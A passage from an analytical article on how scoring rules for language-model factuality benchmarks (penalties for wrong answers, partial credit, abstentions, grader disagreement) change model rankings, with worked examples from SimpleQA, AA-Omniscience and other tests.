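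The paper's formula counts partly correct answers in the denominator, along with wrong answers and abstentions, so replacing abstentions with partly correct answers doesn't change the rate. In the launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues describe the rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, and don't mention partly correct ones. For a model with 10 wrong answers, 10 partly correct answers and 10 abstentions, the first definition gives 33% and the second gives 50%.

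The same flaw affects the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. The second model above would get 8 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its non-hallucination rate, 10.5 in all. If it then answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its total would fall slightly, because it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy but lose about 0.13 as its hallucination rate rose from 10/20 to 10/19.

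This happens when W is greater than 2(1 − C)², which requires a model that answers many questions correctly but also makes a fair number of errors. Such models were rare when the benchmark was new. Claude Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68% and an error share of about 22%, is close to the limit of 20.5%, and rounding in the published figures could put it on either side. The effect is tiny, and turning a wrong answer into a right one still improves both components. Still, a score that combines accuracy with the Net Score would avoid this flaw, since replacing an abstention with a right answer raises both.

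### Eight models from 2024 under five formulas

The table shows how several formulas score the same answers, using Wei and colleagues' original SimpleQA results. The models tested are long out of date, so the table is only of historical interest. The first five columns of figures are percentages, and the last two are points per 100 questions. Each model's rank is in brackets.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Correct given attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
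|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 48.1 | 9.2 | 42.7 (1) | 47.0 (1) | 44.8 (1) | −5.4 (1) | −390.2 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.2 (2) | 38.6 (4) | 38.4 (2) | −22.6 (6) | −509.0 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1 | 35.0 | 28.9 (3) | 44.5 (2) | 35.0 (3) | −7.2 (2) | −296.0 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.9 | 39.6 | 23.5 (4) | 38.9 (3) | 29.3 (4) | −13.4 (3) | −308.6 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 (5) | 8.7 (8) | 8.6 (7) | −81.9 (8) | −805.9 (8) |
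| o1-mini | 63.4 | 28.5 | 8.1 (6) | 11.3 (7) | 9.4 (5) | −55.3 (7) | −562.5 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.3 | 75.0 | 5.7 (7) | 22.8 (5) | 9.1 (6) | −13.6 (4) | −168.0 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.6 | 75.3 | 5.1 (8) | 20.6 (6) | 8.2 (8) | −14.5 (5) | −171.3 (2) |

The table's figures are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers, so a few differ slightly from the published ones. The largest difference is in GPT-4o's correct-given-attempted rate, which Wei and colleagues report as 38.0%, although their counts give 38.6%.

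GPT-4o is second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1. It answered 99% of the questions and got most of them wrong, which barely lowered its accuracy or F-score. With the penalty, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku both overtake it because they refused three questions in four, even though they gave only about a seventh as many right answers. The top four models are in the same order on the F-score as on accuracy. Under c@1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move just ahead of GPT-4o, with 39.0% against 38.6%.

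With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, having got 5.7% of the questions right and not attempted 75%. The models in that column are in exact order of their number of errors, fewest first. Per hundred questions, o1-preview gave 37 more right answers than Claude 3 Sonnet, which add 37 points to its score, and about 29 more wrong ones, which subtract 259.

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first in that column, but 19 of the 25 answers it gave per hundred questions were wrong. Refusing every question scores 0, which beats all eight models, so someone who loses nine times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer would do better to use none of them. The same is true with a penalty of 1, because every model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Wei and colleagues note that a positive score with a penalty of 9 requires a model to get at least 90% of its attempts right, and the best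 of these models got 47% right.

Small gaps in the table don't mean much either. With a penalty of 1, Claude 3 Opus is 0.2 points ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is about nine right answers on 4,326 questions. The estimated error rate of 3% implies about 130 faulty questions. The selection of questions may also have hurt OpenAI's models, because question writers could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. Wei and colleagues point out that the Claude models did poorly too. This shows that the questions are hard for all the models, but they could still be harder for OpenAI's. GPT-4o's fall of four places is too large to be explained by rounding, but some of the 8-point gap between it and Claude 3 Haiku could come from the way the test was made.

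## What is a partly correct answer worth, and who decides the category?

SimpleQA has no partly correct category, so none of the eight models in that table could earn partial credit. Under its grading instructions, a reply that leaves out part of the answer but contradicts nothing counts as not attempted, and one that names a wrong candidate counts as wrong even if it hedges. Wei and colleagues require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure in the reference answer. If that answer is 120k, a reply of 115k is right and one of 113k is wrong.

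By this rule, "25" is a wrong answer to the question about coal coke, whose reference answer is 24.8. AA-Omniscience classes it as partly correct, and CRAG's human graders could call it acceptable, since the error is small. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the reply would earn −1 point under SimpleQA's grading, 0 under AA-Omniscience's and 0.5 under CRAG's.

### When it pays to be vague

Suppose a model is certain of the year in which someone was born, and has a probability q of getting the full date right. Giving the year earns v, the partial credit. Giving the date earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the date is the better choice when

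q > (v + λ)/(1 + λ)

When a wrong answer loses one point, a model should be at least 50% sure of the full date before giving it if the year alone earns nothing, and at least 75% sure if the year earns half a point. Half credit therefore rewards vague answers: a model that is 70% sure of the date averages 0.4 points by giving it and 0.5 by giving only the year, so it scores better by withholding a date that is probably right.

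The vague answer may be wrong too. If the year has a probability r of being right, giving it earns rv − λ(1 − r) on average, which beats a refusal when r is greater than λ/(v + λ). With a penalty of 1 and half credit, this threshold is two-thirds. With no partial credit, it is 100%, so a vague answer can lose points but never gain any. The table shows the average points for a model that assigns a 40% probability to the date and 90% to the year.

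| Scoring rule | Full date | Year only | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no partial credit (accuracy) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1, no partial credit | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1, half credit | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |

The model has the same information in every row, but its best reply is the date in the first, a refusal in the second and the year in the third. The year alone is useless for filling in a passport form, but it may be enough for someone trying to place a composer in the history of music.

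### How much is a year worth?

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) argues that refusing to answer can throw away useful knowledge. When ChatGPT was asked several times for Mark Bils's date of birth, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The right date is December 1, 1958, so all three are wrong, but the model could evidently have given the correct year.

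They built a set of 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each, ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the acceptable answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The most specific answer earns a full point, and the credit shrinks by a constant factor with each step down the list. The researchers don't set a value for that factor.

One method draws several replies from a model and returns what they have in common. On Google's PaLM 2-M, it cut errors from 50% to about 36%, and so did telling the model that it could say "I don't know". The instruction led to 20% refusals and 5% coarser correct answers, while combining replies led to 7% refusals and 20% coarser correct answers. If coarser answers earned nothing, a score that penalises wrong answers would barely separate the two. Half credit would add 10 points per hundred questions for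 combining replies and 2.5 for the instruction.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) bases the credit on how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. For dates, the starting window is 1,000 years. Naming the year narrows it by a factor of 1,000, and naming the day by a factor of 365,000. The credit for the right year is the ratio of the logarithms of these factors, log 1,000/log 365,000, or 0.54 of a point. A decade is worth 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer loses a point, so a model that is certain of the year should give the full date only if it is more than 77% sure of it.

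Their experiments show that vague answers can raise a model's accuracy if any true answer counts as fully correct. When they cut the dates given by a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, back to the century, its accuracy rose from 14% to 87%, but its score by information was only 3 points per hundred questions. With another small model, Ministral 3 3B, cutting dates back to the year gave 75% accuracy and 15 points. Training it to choose its own level of detail gave slightly lower accuracy, 70%, but twice as many points. For the much larger Gemma 4 31B, however, the fixed rule scored 30 points on dates and the training only 16.

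A logarithm is less arbitrary than a flat half point, but it still depends on the starting window. Anyone asking about a living footballer already knows the century, but "the twentieth century" would still earn 0.18. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their formula ignores such differences in context. Coarser answers are also easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, and partial credit would reward it for knowledge it doesn't have.

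### Grading an answer in parts

Longer answers can be right in some places and wrong in others. GAMUT, the benchmark introduced in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, applies about 15 checks to each reply. A check that the reply meets earns 1 point, one it partly meets 0.5, and one it misses 0. If the reply contradicts the check, it loses 2 points, so a falsehood costs more than an omission. Writing m, p, o and x for the numbers of checks met, partly met, omitted and contradicted, the score is

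(m + 0.5p − 2x)/(m + p + o + 2x)

GAMUT computes this separately for three levels of importance, which count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total.

Contradictions also enlarge the denominator, so they lower the score slightly more than subtracting 2 points alone would. Suppose a reply meets 10 of 15 equally important checks and omits 5, for a score of 0.67. Adding one more fact would raise the score to 0.73 if the fact is correct and lower it to 0.50 if it is wrong. The loss is two and a half times the gain, so the model should include the fact only if it is more than 71% sure.

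The penalty for contradictions affects the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 met 45% of the checks and contradicted 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52% but contradicted 5.9%, and scored lower, 51.8 against 53.1. If contradictions counted as omissions and all checks had equal weight, Gemini would lead by about 58 to 52. The credit for partly met checks matters less because every model has a similar share, between 9% and 14%.

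*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to test knowledge of the Saudi dialect of Arabic. It awards points for each part of the expected answer and deducts points for errors the reply introduces, with no lower limit on the score. GPT-5.6 had both the highest score on any single question, 89%, and the lowest, −45%.

### A ladder that favours complete answers

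Vietnam's high school graduation exam, which 1.13 million candidates took in 2025, goes the other way and pays little for partial knowledge. In one part, each question consists of four statements to mark as true or false:

| Statements judged correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mark | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Proportional mark | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

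The fourth correct statement is worth five times as much as the first. One reason to mark this way is that proportional credit rewards guessing more. Someone who tosses a coin for every statement would average 0.50 points per question under proportional marking, but only 0.31 on the official scale.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested eight language models on exams from 2025 and 2026 and measured how far the official mark fell below the proportional one. The shortfall ranged from 0.020 points per question for GPT-5.5 to 0.159 for InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but got all four right on only 81% of the questions, so it earned 0.884 points per question instead of 0.926. On the 2025 history exam, that difference lowered it from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th.

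The shortfall depends on how many errors a model makes and how they are spread across questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 93.5% of statements correctly, slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B, but earned 0.881 points per question, slightly less than Qwen3.5-27B, because its errors affected more questions.

Nguyen and colleagues see the ladder as a way for an institution to avoid giving credit for knowledge it can't rely on. One of their examples suggests that it can also reward luck. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 11 of 16 statements right, and so did a fixed pattern of answers that they used for every question without reading any. The model earned 1.75 points, with 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions, while the fixed pattern earned 2.35, with 2, 4, 1 and 4 right.

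### Striking out wrong options

Multiple-choice tests can measure partial knowledge by asking candidates to strike out the options they believe are wrong. *Check The Scoreboard* tries two versions of this idea, which it traces to Coombs and colleagues (1956). In the simpler one, the score is the share of wrong options struck out, or zero if the candidate strikes out the right answer. On a question with four options, a candidate who can rule out two earns two-thirds of a point. But a candidate who knows nothing can strike out two at random and get the same score half the time, averaging a third of a point.

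The other version adds a penalty. Each wrong option struck out earns 1/(n − 1) points, where n is the number of options, and striking out the right answer loses a full point. A random strike scores zero on average. Striking out an option raises the expected score if that option's chance of being the right answer is less than 1/n, or 25% with four options.

The results also depend on how readily a model eliminates options. The 31 models tested included several from the LLaMA 3.1 family, which tended not to eliminate options. Such a model misses points if it could have identified more of the wrong options, so its score may understate its knowledge.

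### Category boundaries as hidden weights

Moving a reply from one category to another can change the score as much as changing a weight. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong, the model loses the point it earned and incurs the penalty λ, so its score falls by 1 + λ points. The larger the penalty, the more the score depends on how the grader separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, compares human and automatic grades for GPT-4o's answers. The human raters accepted 72.0% and the grading model 62.1%. In most disagreements, only the humans accepted the answer, for instance because it was consistent with the law but not specific enough for the grading model. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer doubles this gap of about 10 points, so the same answers score 44 points under the human grades and 24 under the automatic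 ones.

Merging two categories, as CRAG's automatic grading does with perfect and acceptable answers, can have the same effect. In the human grading by Yang and colleagues, ChatGPT Plus gave 59.8% perfect answers, 13.3% acceptable and 25.0% wrong, while Meta's system gave 52.5%, 9.7% and 16.0%. With half credit for acceptable answers, they are practically tied at 41.5 and 41.4. With full credit, ChatGPT Plus leads by about 2 points, and with no credit, Meta's system leads by about the same amount. Their scores are equal at a partial credit of 0.47.

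Where the line between right and wrong is drawn can matter even more. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) graded the same replies from twelve models to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation in two ways. Strict matching accepts a reply if its wording is close enough to the reference answer or if it contains exactly the same numbers. The other method uses a small grading model, Microsoft's phi4-mini, instead of strict matching on three of the four types of question. The ranks are in brackets.

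| Model | Strict matching (%) | Grading model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 (1) | 89.7 (9) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8 (6) | 87.2 (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 (10) | 94.8 (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1 (12) | 92.4 (7) |

Only one of the twelve models, Kimi K2, kept its rank. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship. If a reply counted as right whenever either method accepted it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill would rise from last place to joint first.

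Some of these moves mean little, because seven of the twelve models were within four points of each other under strict matching. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of nearly 19 points is harder to dismiss. After adjusting for the task and the model, Pall found that reply length didn't predict which failures the grading model would overturn, so strict matching doesn't appear to penalize long replies.

The grading model isn't a reliable standard either. Pall reviewed 174 replies on which phi4-mini disagreed with a second grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sided with phi4-mini on only 43%. Pall thinks strict matching suits a company whose software has to read the answers automatically, while a grading model comes closer to measuring whether the answers are right in substance.

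### Where graders disagree

Graders mostly agree on clear cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 replies. Most disagreements were over replies that Gemini had labelled "partially" or "other". The study leaves these replies out of its analysis, but a benchmark that gives partial credit has to use those labels.

*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) shows that graders agree less often when partly correct answers have their own category. A human and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. They agreed on 84% when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same grade, but on only 69% under a stricter comparison.

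People have trouble with these distinctions too. Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators which of two answers was more specific, and the annotators agreed on 68% of 200 pairs. Their kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar problem with answers that slightly overstate what a source supports. Its author and the better of two grading models agreed on 22 of 30 parts of answers, for a kappa of 0.61, although both could easily tell whether a part had been answered at all.

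Even refusals can be hard to identify. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a human and a grading model disagreed about abstention in 16% of cases, and in 10 of the 16 disputed cases only the grading model labelled the reply an abstention. If such a reply is actually a wrong answer, labelling it an abstention spares the model the whole penalty for being wrong.

An automatic grader may give the same answer a different verdict the second time. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran four automatic graders twice on the same answers. The verdicts most likely to change were "cannot judge" and intermediate ones such as "coarser" and "partial". Most of the answers given these verdicts were right, including 79% to 89% of those marked "cannot judge". The researchers recommend giving similar scores to verdicts that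 graders easily confuse, and keeping large score differences for verdicts that graders can repeat. Vietnam's ladder has its largest step between three and four correct statements, but markers check each statement against an answer key and don't have to use their judgement.

Another remedy is to make each decision smaller. *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists and grades every item as right or wrong. A model that gives four correct items and one wrong one still gets credit for the four, because its F-score combines the share of its items that are right with the share of the reference list it found. Human graders and the grading model agreed on 93% of 3,313 items, with a kappa of 0.79. GAMUT also divides grading into many narrow checks. Two of its three grading models ranked all 14 systems identically, and the third gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but kept nearly the same order.

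*The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades for each reply. According to Feng and colleagues, averaging reduces random variation but does not correct for a grader that is consistently too strict, as graders often are when they see only the reference answers.

Published scores can also differ because researchers rewrite the grading instructions. The SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect, whereas the original would usually count them as not attempted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts a question as not attempted whenever the grading model fails to return a usable grade. Neither choice affects accuracy much, since incorrect and not-attempted replies both earn nothing. Under a penalised score, the model would lose λ points for each incomplete answer that *Cortex* counts as incorrect.

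### Questions with no answer

About 12% of CRAG's questions rest on a false premise. For example, one asks for the name of the rap album Taylor Swift made before turning to pop, but she made no such album. A system that points out the false premise can earn the full point, but one that says "I don't know" gets zero, as it would on any other question.

Other tests, like BBQ, treat a refusal as the correct reply to some questions. Suppose a test mixes such questions with ordinary ones, and a model believes that a given question has a probability u of having no answer. Refusing then earns u points on average, and answering pays only when

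q > (u + λ)/(1 + λ)

This is the formula for vague answers with u in place of v. Even with no penalty, a model that assigns a 30% chance to the question having no answer should refuse unless its answer is more than 30% likely to be right.

The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI) in Germany uses only questions of this kind in one of its tests. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes how researchers invented 200 species names and presented them to 57 models. A model earns 3 points for refusing, 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for claiming intermediate knowledge, and 0 for claiming extensive knowledge. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge of at most 0.5% of the species, while the weakest did so for about 65%.

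The result depends heavily on how one scores claims of limited knowledge. If they count as partial hallucinations, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%. The scoring is lenient towards them, since a model that claimed limited knowledge of all 200 species would average 2 points out of 3, although every species is invented. A program that refused every question would get full marks, so the test can't distinguish a model that recognises invented names from one that knows no biology. To do that, the test would also need to include real species and award points for describing them correctly.

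## At what penalty do two models change places?

Model X, which answered all 100 questions, scores higher than the more cautious model Y when there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and Y scores higher when the penalty is one point. Their scores must therefore be equal at some penalty in between.

### One straight line per model

On a graph with the penalty λ along the bottom and the penalised score up the side, each model is a straight line. The line starts at C + vP, the score with no penalty, and falls by W for each unit of penalty. Per 100 questions, X's line starts at 60 points and falls by 40, while Y's starts at 50 and falls by 10. To find where two lines cross, set the scores equal:

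C₁ + vP₁ − λW₁ = C₂ + vP₂ − λW₂

Solving for λ gives the crossing penalty:

λ* = [(C₁ − C₂) + v(P₁ − P₂)]/(W₁ − W₂)

The top of the fraction is the first model's lead when errors carry no penalty, and the bottom is the number of extra errors it makes. For X and Y, λ* is 10/30, or 1/3, and at that penalty both score 46.7. For every hundred SimpleQA questions, o4-mini got 4.6 more right than GPT-5-mini and 56 more wrong. Their λ* is 0.08, so even a penalty of 0.1 points puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

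The crossing is easier to interpret as a confidence threshold, λ*/(1 + λ*). Without partly correct answers, this threshold is the number of extra right answers divided by the number of extra answers. X answered 40 more questions than Y and got 10 more right, so the threshold is 25%. For o4-mini, the threshold is under 8%. Choosing between two such models therefore means deciding whether the extra answers are worth having when only that share of them is right.

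Partial credit changes the penalty at which two models change places if one model earns it more often than the other. In CRAG's human grading, ChatGPT Plus had 7.3 more perfect answers per hundred than Meta's system, 3.6 more acceptable ones and 9 more wrong ones. The two change places at a penalty of 0.81 if acceptable answers score nothing, 1.01 if they score half a point and 1.21 if they score a full point. CRAG uses half credit and a penalty of 1, which is almost exactly where the two systems change places.

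### When the order can't change

A model never scores below another if its line starts at least as high and falls no faster. With no partial credit, that means it has at least as many right answers and no more wrong ones. If it is strictly better on both counts, the formula gives a negative λ*, which would reward errors. If both models make the same number of errors, the lines are parallel and λ* does not exist. In every other case, the model with more right answers also makes more errors, and the lines cross exactly once, at a penalty of zero or more. Of the 28 pairs among the eight 2024 models in the SimpleQA table, 17 change places at some penalty and 11 never do.

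A penalty has no effect on the ranking when every model answers every question and no answer is partly correct. W is then 1 − C, and the score becomes

S = C − λ(1 − C) = (1 + λ)C − λ

When no model on a leaderboard abstains, the formula multiplies every model's accuracy by the same number and subtracts the same amount. A penalty of any size therefore changes the scores and the gaps between them, but leaves the models ranked by accuracy.

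The same is true if all the models abstain equally often, even on different questions. More generally, when nothing is partly correct, a model with higher accuracy falls behind only if

C₁ − C₂ < t × (difference in the share of questions attempted)

With a penalty of 1, the threshold t is 50%. A model that leads its rival and attempts 10 more questions per hundred is therefore not overtaken if it gets at least 5 more right. If its lead in accuracy is as large as the difference in attempts, the rival cannot overtake it at any penalty.

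Partly correct answers can change the order of two models even if neither refuses a question. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and another gets 55 right, 20 partly right and 25 wrong. If partly correct answers earn nothing, the models change places at a penalty of 1/3. If they earn half credit, the second model is ahead even with no penalty.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon

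On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a Net Score of 46 on AA-Omniscience v1.1. If Net Score is still C − W, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2, which, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic released later that month.

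Carbon's Net Score and its hallucination rate, W/(1 − C), give two equations:

C − W = 0.54 and W = 0.11(1 − C)

Substituting the second into the first gives 1.11C = 0.65, so Carbon was right on 58.6% of the questions and wrong on 4.6%. With no partial credit, the crossing is

λ* = (68 − 58.6)/(22 − 4.6) = 9.4/17.4 = 0.54

Fable 5.1 leads Carbon when the penalty is below about 35%, and Carbon leads when it is higher. Someone who loses as much from an error as they gain from a right answer should prefer Carbon, while someone who can easily check answers might prefer Fable.

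Artificial Analysis rounds the published figures to whole numbers, so an accuracy of 68% could be anything from 67.5% to 68.5%. Trying the extreme values of all four figures gives a λ* between 0.48 and 0.60, and a threshold between 32% and 38%. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the benchmark's penalty, which would put it inside that range. With the halved penalty, Fable 5.1 would score 57.0 and Carbon 56.3 from the rounded figures, too close to tell which was ahead.

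Half credit for partly correct answers would have little effect on the penalty at which the two models change places, unless one model gave many more of these answers than the other. That penalty would rise by about 0.03 for each percentage point by which Fable 5.1's share of partly correct answers exceeded Carbon's.

### Adding a third model

Second place in the same standings went to Claude Opus 5.5, with a Net Score of 48. Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 66% for Opus 5.5 at another effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Suppose its accuracy was the same at the setting that scored 48, so that it was wrong on 18% of the questions. The order of the three models would then change three times:

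| Penalty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon |
| 0.50 to 0.54 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Carbon |
| 0.54 to 0.55 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Fable 5.1 |
| Above 0.55 | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |

Opus 5.5's brief lead is well within the rounding error. If its accuracy were 65%, it would never lead. The complete reversal is more robust, since it requires only that Opus 5.5's accuracy was between the other two models' accuracies.

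Since each pair can change places at most once, N models can have up to N(N − 1)/2 crossings. That is 3 for three models and 3,655 for the 86 models that Artificial Analysis had tested when it launched version 1.1. The lead can change at most N − 1 times as the penalty rises, because each new leader makes fewer errors than the one before, so a model that loses the lead can't regain it.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and could take the lead from Carbon as the penalty rises. Its Net Score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Argon made fewer errors than Carbon, but it would overtake Carbon only at a penalty of at least about 4, which corresponds to a threshold of about 80%.

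A model that refused every question would score zero at every penalty, giving a flat line. Another model's line meets it at λ = C/W, which is about 3.1 for Fable 5.1 and 13 for Carbon. The corresponding thresholds, 76% and 93%, are the models' correct-given-attempted rates. Above those penalties, a user would do better with no answers than with all of the model's answers.

### Lines of equal score

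Another graph shows all the penalties at once. Put the share of wrong answers along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side, so that each model is a point. The points lie inside a triangle, because the two shares can't add up to more than 1. With no partial credit, all models with the same penalised score S lie on the line

C = S + λW

The slope of a line of equal score is the penalty. With no penalty, the lines are horizontal, so only the height of a point matters. With a penalty of 1, they rise at 45 degrees. Two models tie when the lines are parallel to the one that joins their points, so λ* is the slope of that joining line. Models that answer everything lie on the triangle's sloping edge, which runs down from all right to all wrong. A model higher up that edge has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher at any penalty.

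Two versions of Claude Fable got the same score in the first version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, and 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore got 23.8% of all questions wrong, and Fable 5 got 22.0% wrong. The newer version gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so both scored 43.4 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Fable 5.1 would have scored higher at any penalty below 1, and Fable 5 at any penalty above 1.

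The lines of equal F-score are straight too, but they aren't parallel. Rearranging F = 2C/(1 + C + W) gives

C = F(1 + W)/(2 − F)

These lines fan out from a point one unit directly to the left of the corner where both shares are zero. Each line's slope, F/(2 − F), is the fixed penalty equivalent to the F-score at that level. The penalty is a third at an F-score of 50% and reaches 1 only at a perfect score.

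Fable 5.1 and Carbon have F-scores of 71.6% and 71.8% when partly correct answers are left out. The line of equal F-score near them has a slope of about 0.56, almost the same as their crossing penalty of 0.54. A leaderboard based on the F-score would show them nearly tied, although one was wrong on 22% of the questions and the other on less than 5%.

### How precise is the crossing?

Artificial Analysis runs each of version 1.1's 3,000 questions once. Another 3,000 questions on the same topics would give slightly different shares. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points for Fable 5.1's accuracy and 1.5 for its share of wrong answers, and both make λ* uncertain too.

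If the two models' results were unrelated, the 95% interval for the penalty at which they change places would run from about 0.38 to 0.73, even if the published figures were exact. Many of the same questions are probably hard for both models, which would narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores on individual questions, it would run from about 0.42 to 0.67. There is little doubt that the models change places, because Fable 5.1 leads by 9.4 points with no penalty, Carbon leads by 8 with a penalty of 1, and both gaps are more than four times their standard error.

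Anyone with the grades for each question can estimate the interval by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 3,000 questions at random from the original 3,000, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take both models' grades together, so that the sample preserves any tendency to miss the same questions.
3. Recalculate the four shares for each model, and then λ*.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

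Only questions on which the two models' replies fall into different categories affect λ*. A question both models get right adds the same amount to each total, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from version 1.1, which lowered most models' Net Scores, but removing a question that two models both got right doesn't change their λ*. A set of 3,000 questions may therefore contain only a few hundred that help to separate two similar models.

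Artificial Analysis also compared Net Scores on the benchmark's public and private questions. Across the 86 models, the correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. These figures are reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but the correlation is high partly because the models differ so much in ability. Two models with similar scores could still swap places between the two sets.

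Resampling also can't detect a grading model that makes the same mistake every time. If one in a hundred of Fable 5.1's replies was partly correct but graded as wrong, correcting those grades would move the penalty at which Fable 5.1 and Carbon change places from 0.54 to 0.57.

The interval becomes very wide when two models make almost the same number of errors, because the denominator of λ* is then close to zero. The two versions of Claude Fable differed by only 1.8 points in both right and wrong answers. On 6,000 questions, if their results were unrelated, the interval for λ* would run from nearly 0 to about 10. In some resamples one version would be better on both counts, so there would be no crossing. For such a pair, reporting how often each model scores higher at a few chosen penalties is more useful.

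## How far do rankings move in published tests?

Two models may change places at some penalty without the rest of a leaderboard changing much. For the eight 2024 models on SimpleQA, the rank correlation between accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 is only 0.45, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. Of five studies published since November 2025, those that report a rank correlation found smaller changes.

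### The launch of AA-Omniscience

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models, at 39% each. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the Omniscience Index, now called Net Score, with 4.8 points and an accuracy of 36%. The table compares these three models and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku at several penalties, using Jackson and colleagues' published figures. Scores are points per 100 questions, with each model's rank among the four in brackets.

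| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 (1=) | 39.0 | 19.5 (2) | 0.0 (2) | −58.6 (3) |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39 (1=) | 49.4 | 14.3 (3) | −10.4 (4) | −84.5 (4) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 (3) | 31.2 | 20.4 (1) | 4.8 (1) | −42.0 (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 (4) | 21.8 | 5.1 (4) | −5.8 (3) | −38.6 (1) |

GPT-5 made about ten more errors per hundred questions than Grok 4, so any penalty puts it behind Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus overtakes GPT-5 at a penalty of about 0.16 and overtakes Grok 4 at about 0.4. The second figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.52, because the published accuracies are whole numbers. If Artificial Analysis had halved the penalty, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a later version, the published accuracies would not have shown whether Claude 4.1 Opus or Grok 4 was ahead.

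The top model also varies by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, and GPT-5.1 led in business. Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. Someone choosing a model for a hospital might therefore learn more from the health scores than from changing the penalty in the overall score.

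### Eight reversals

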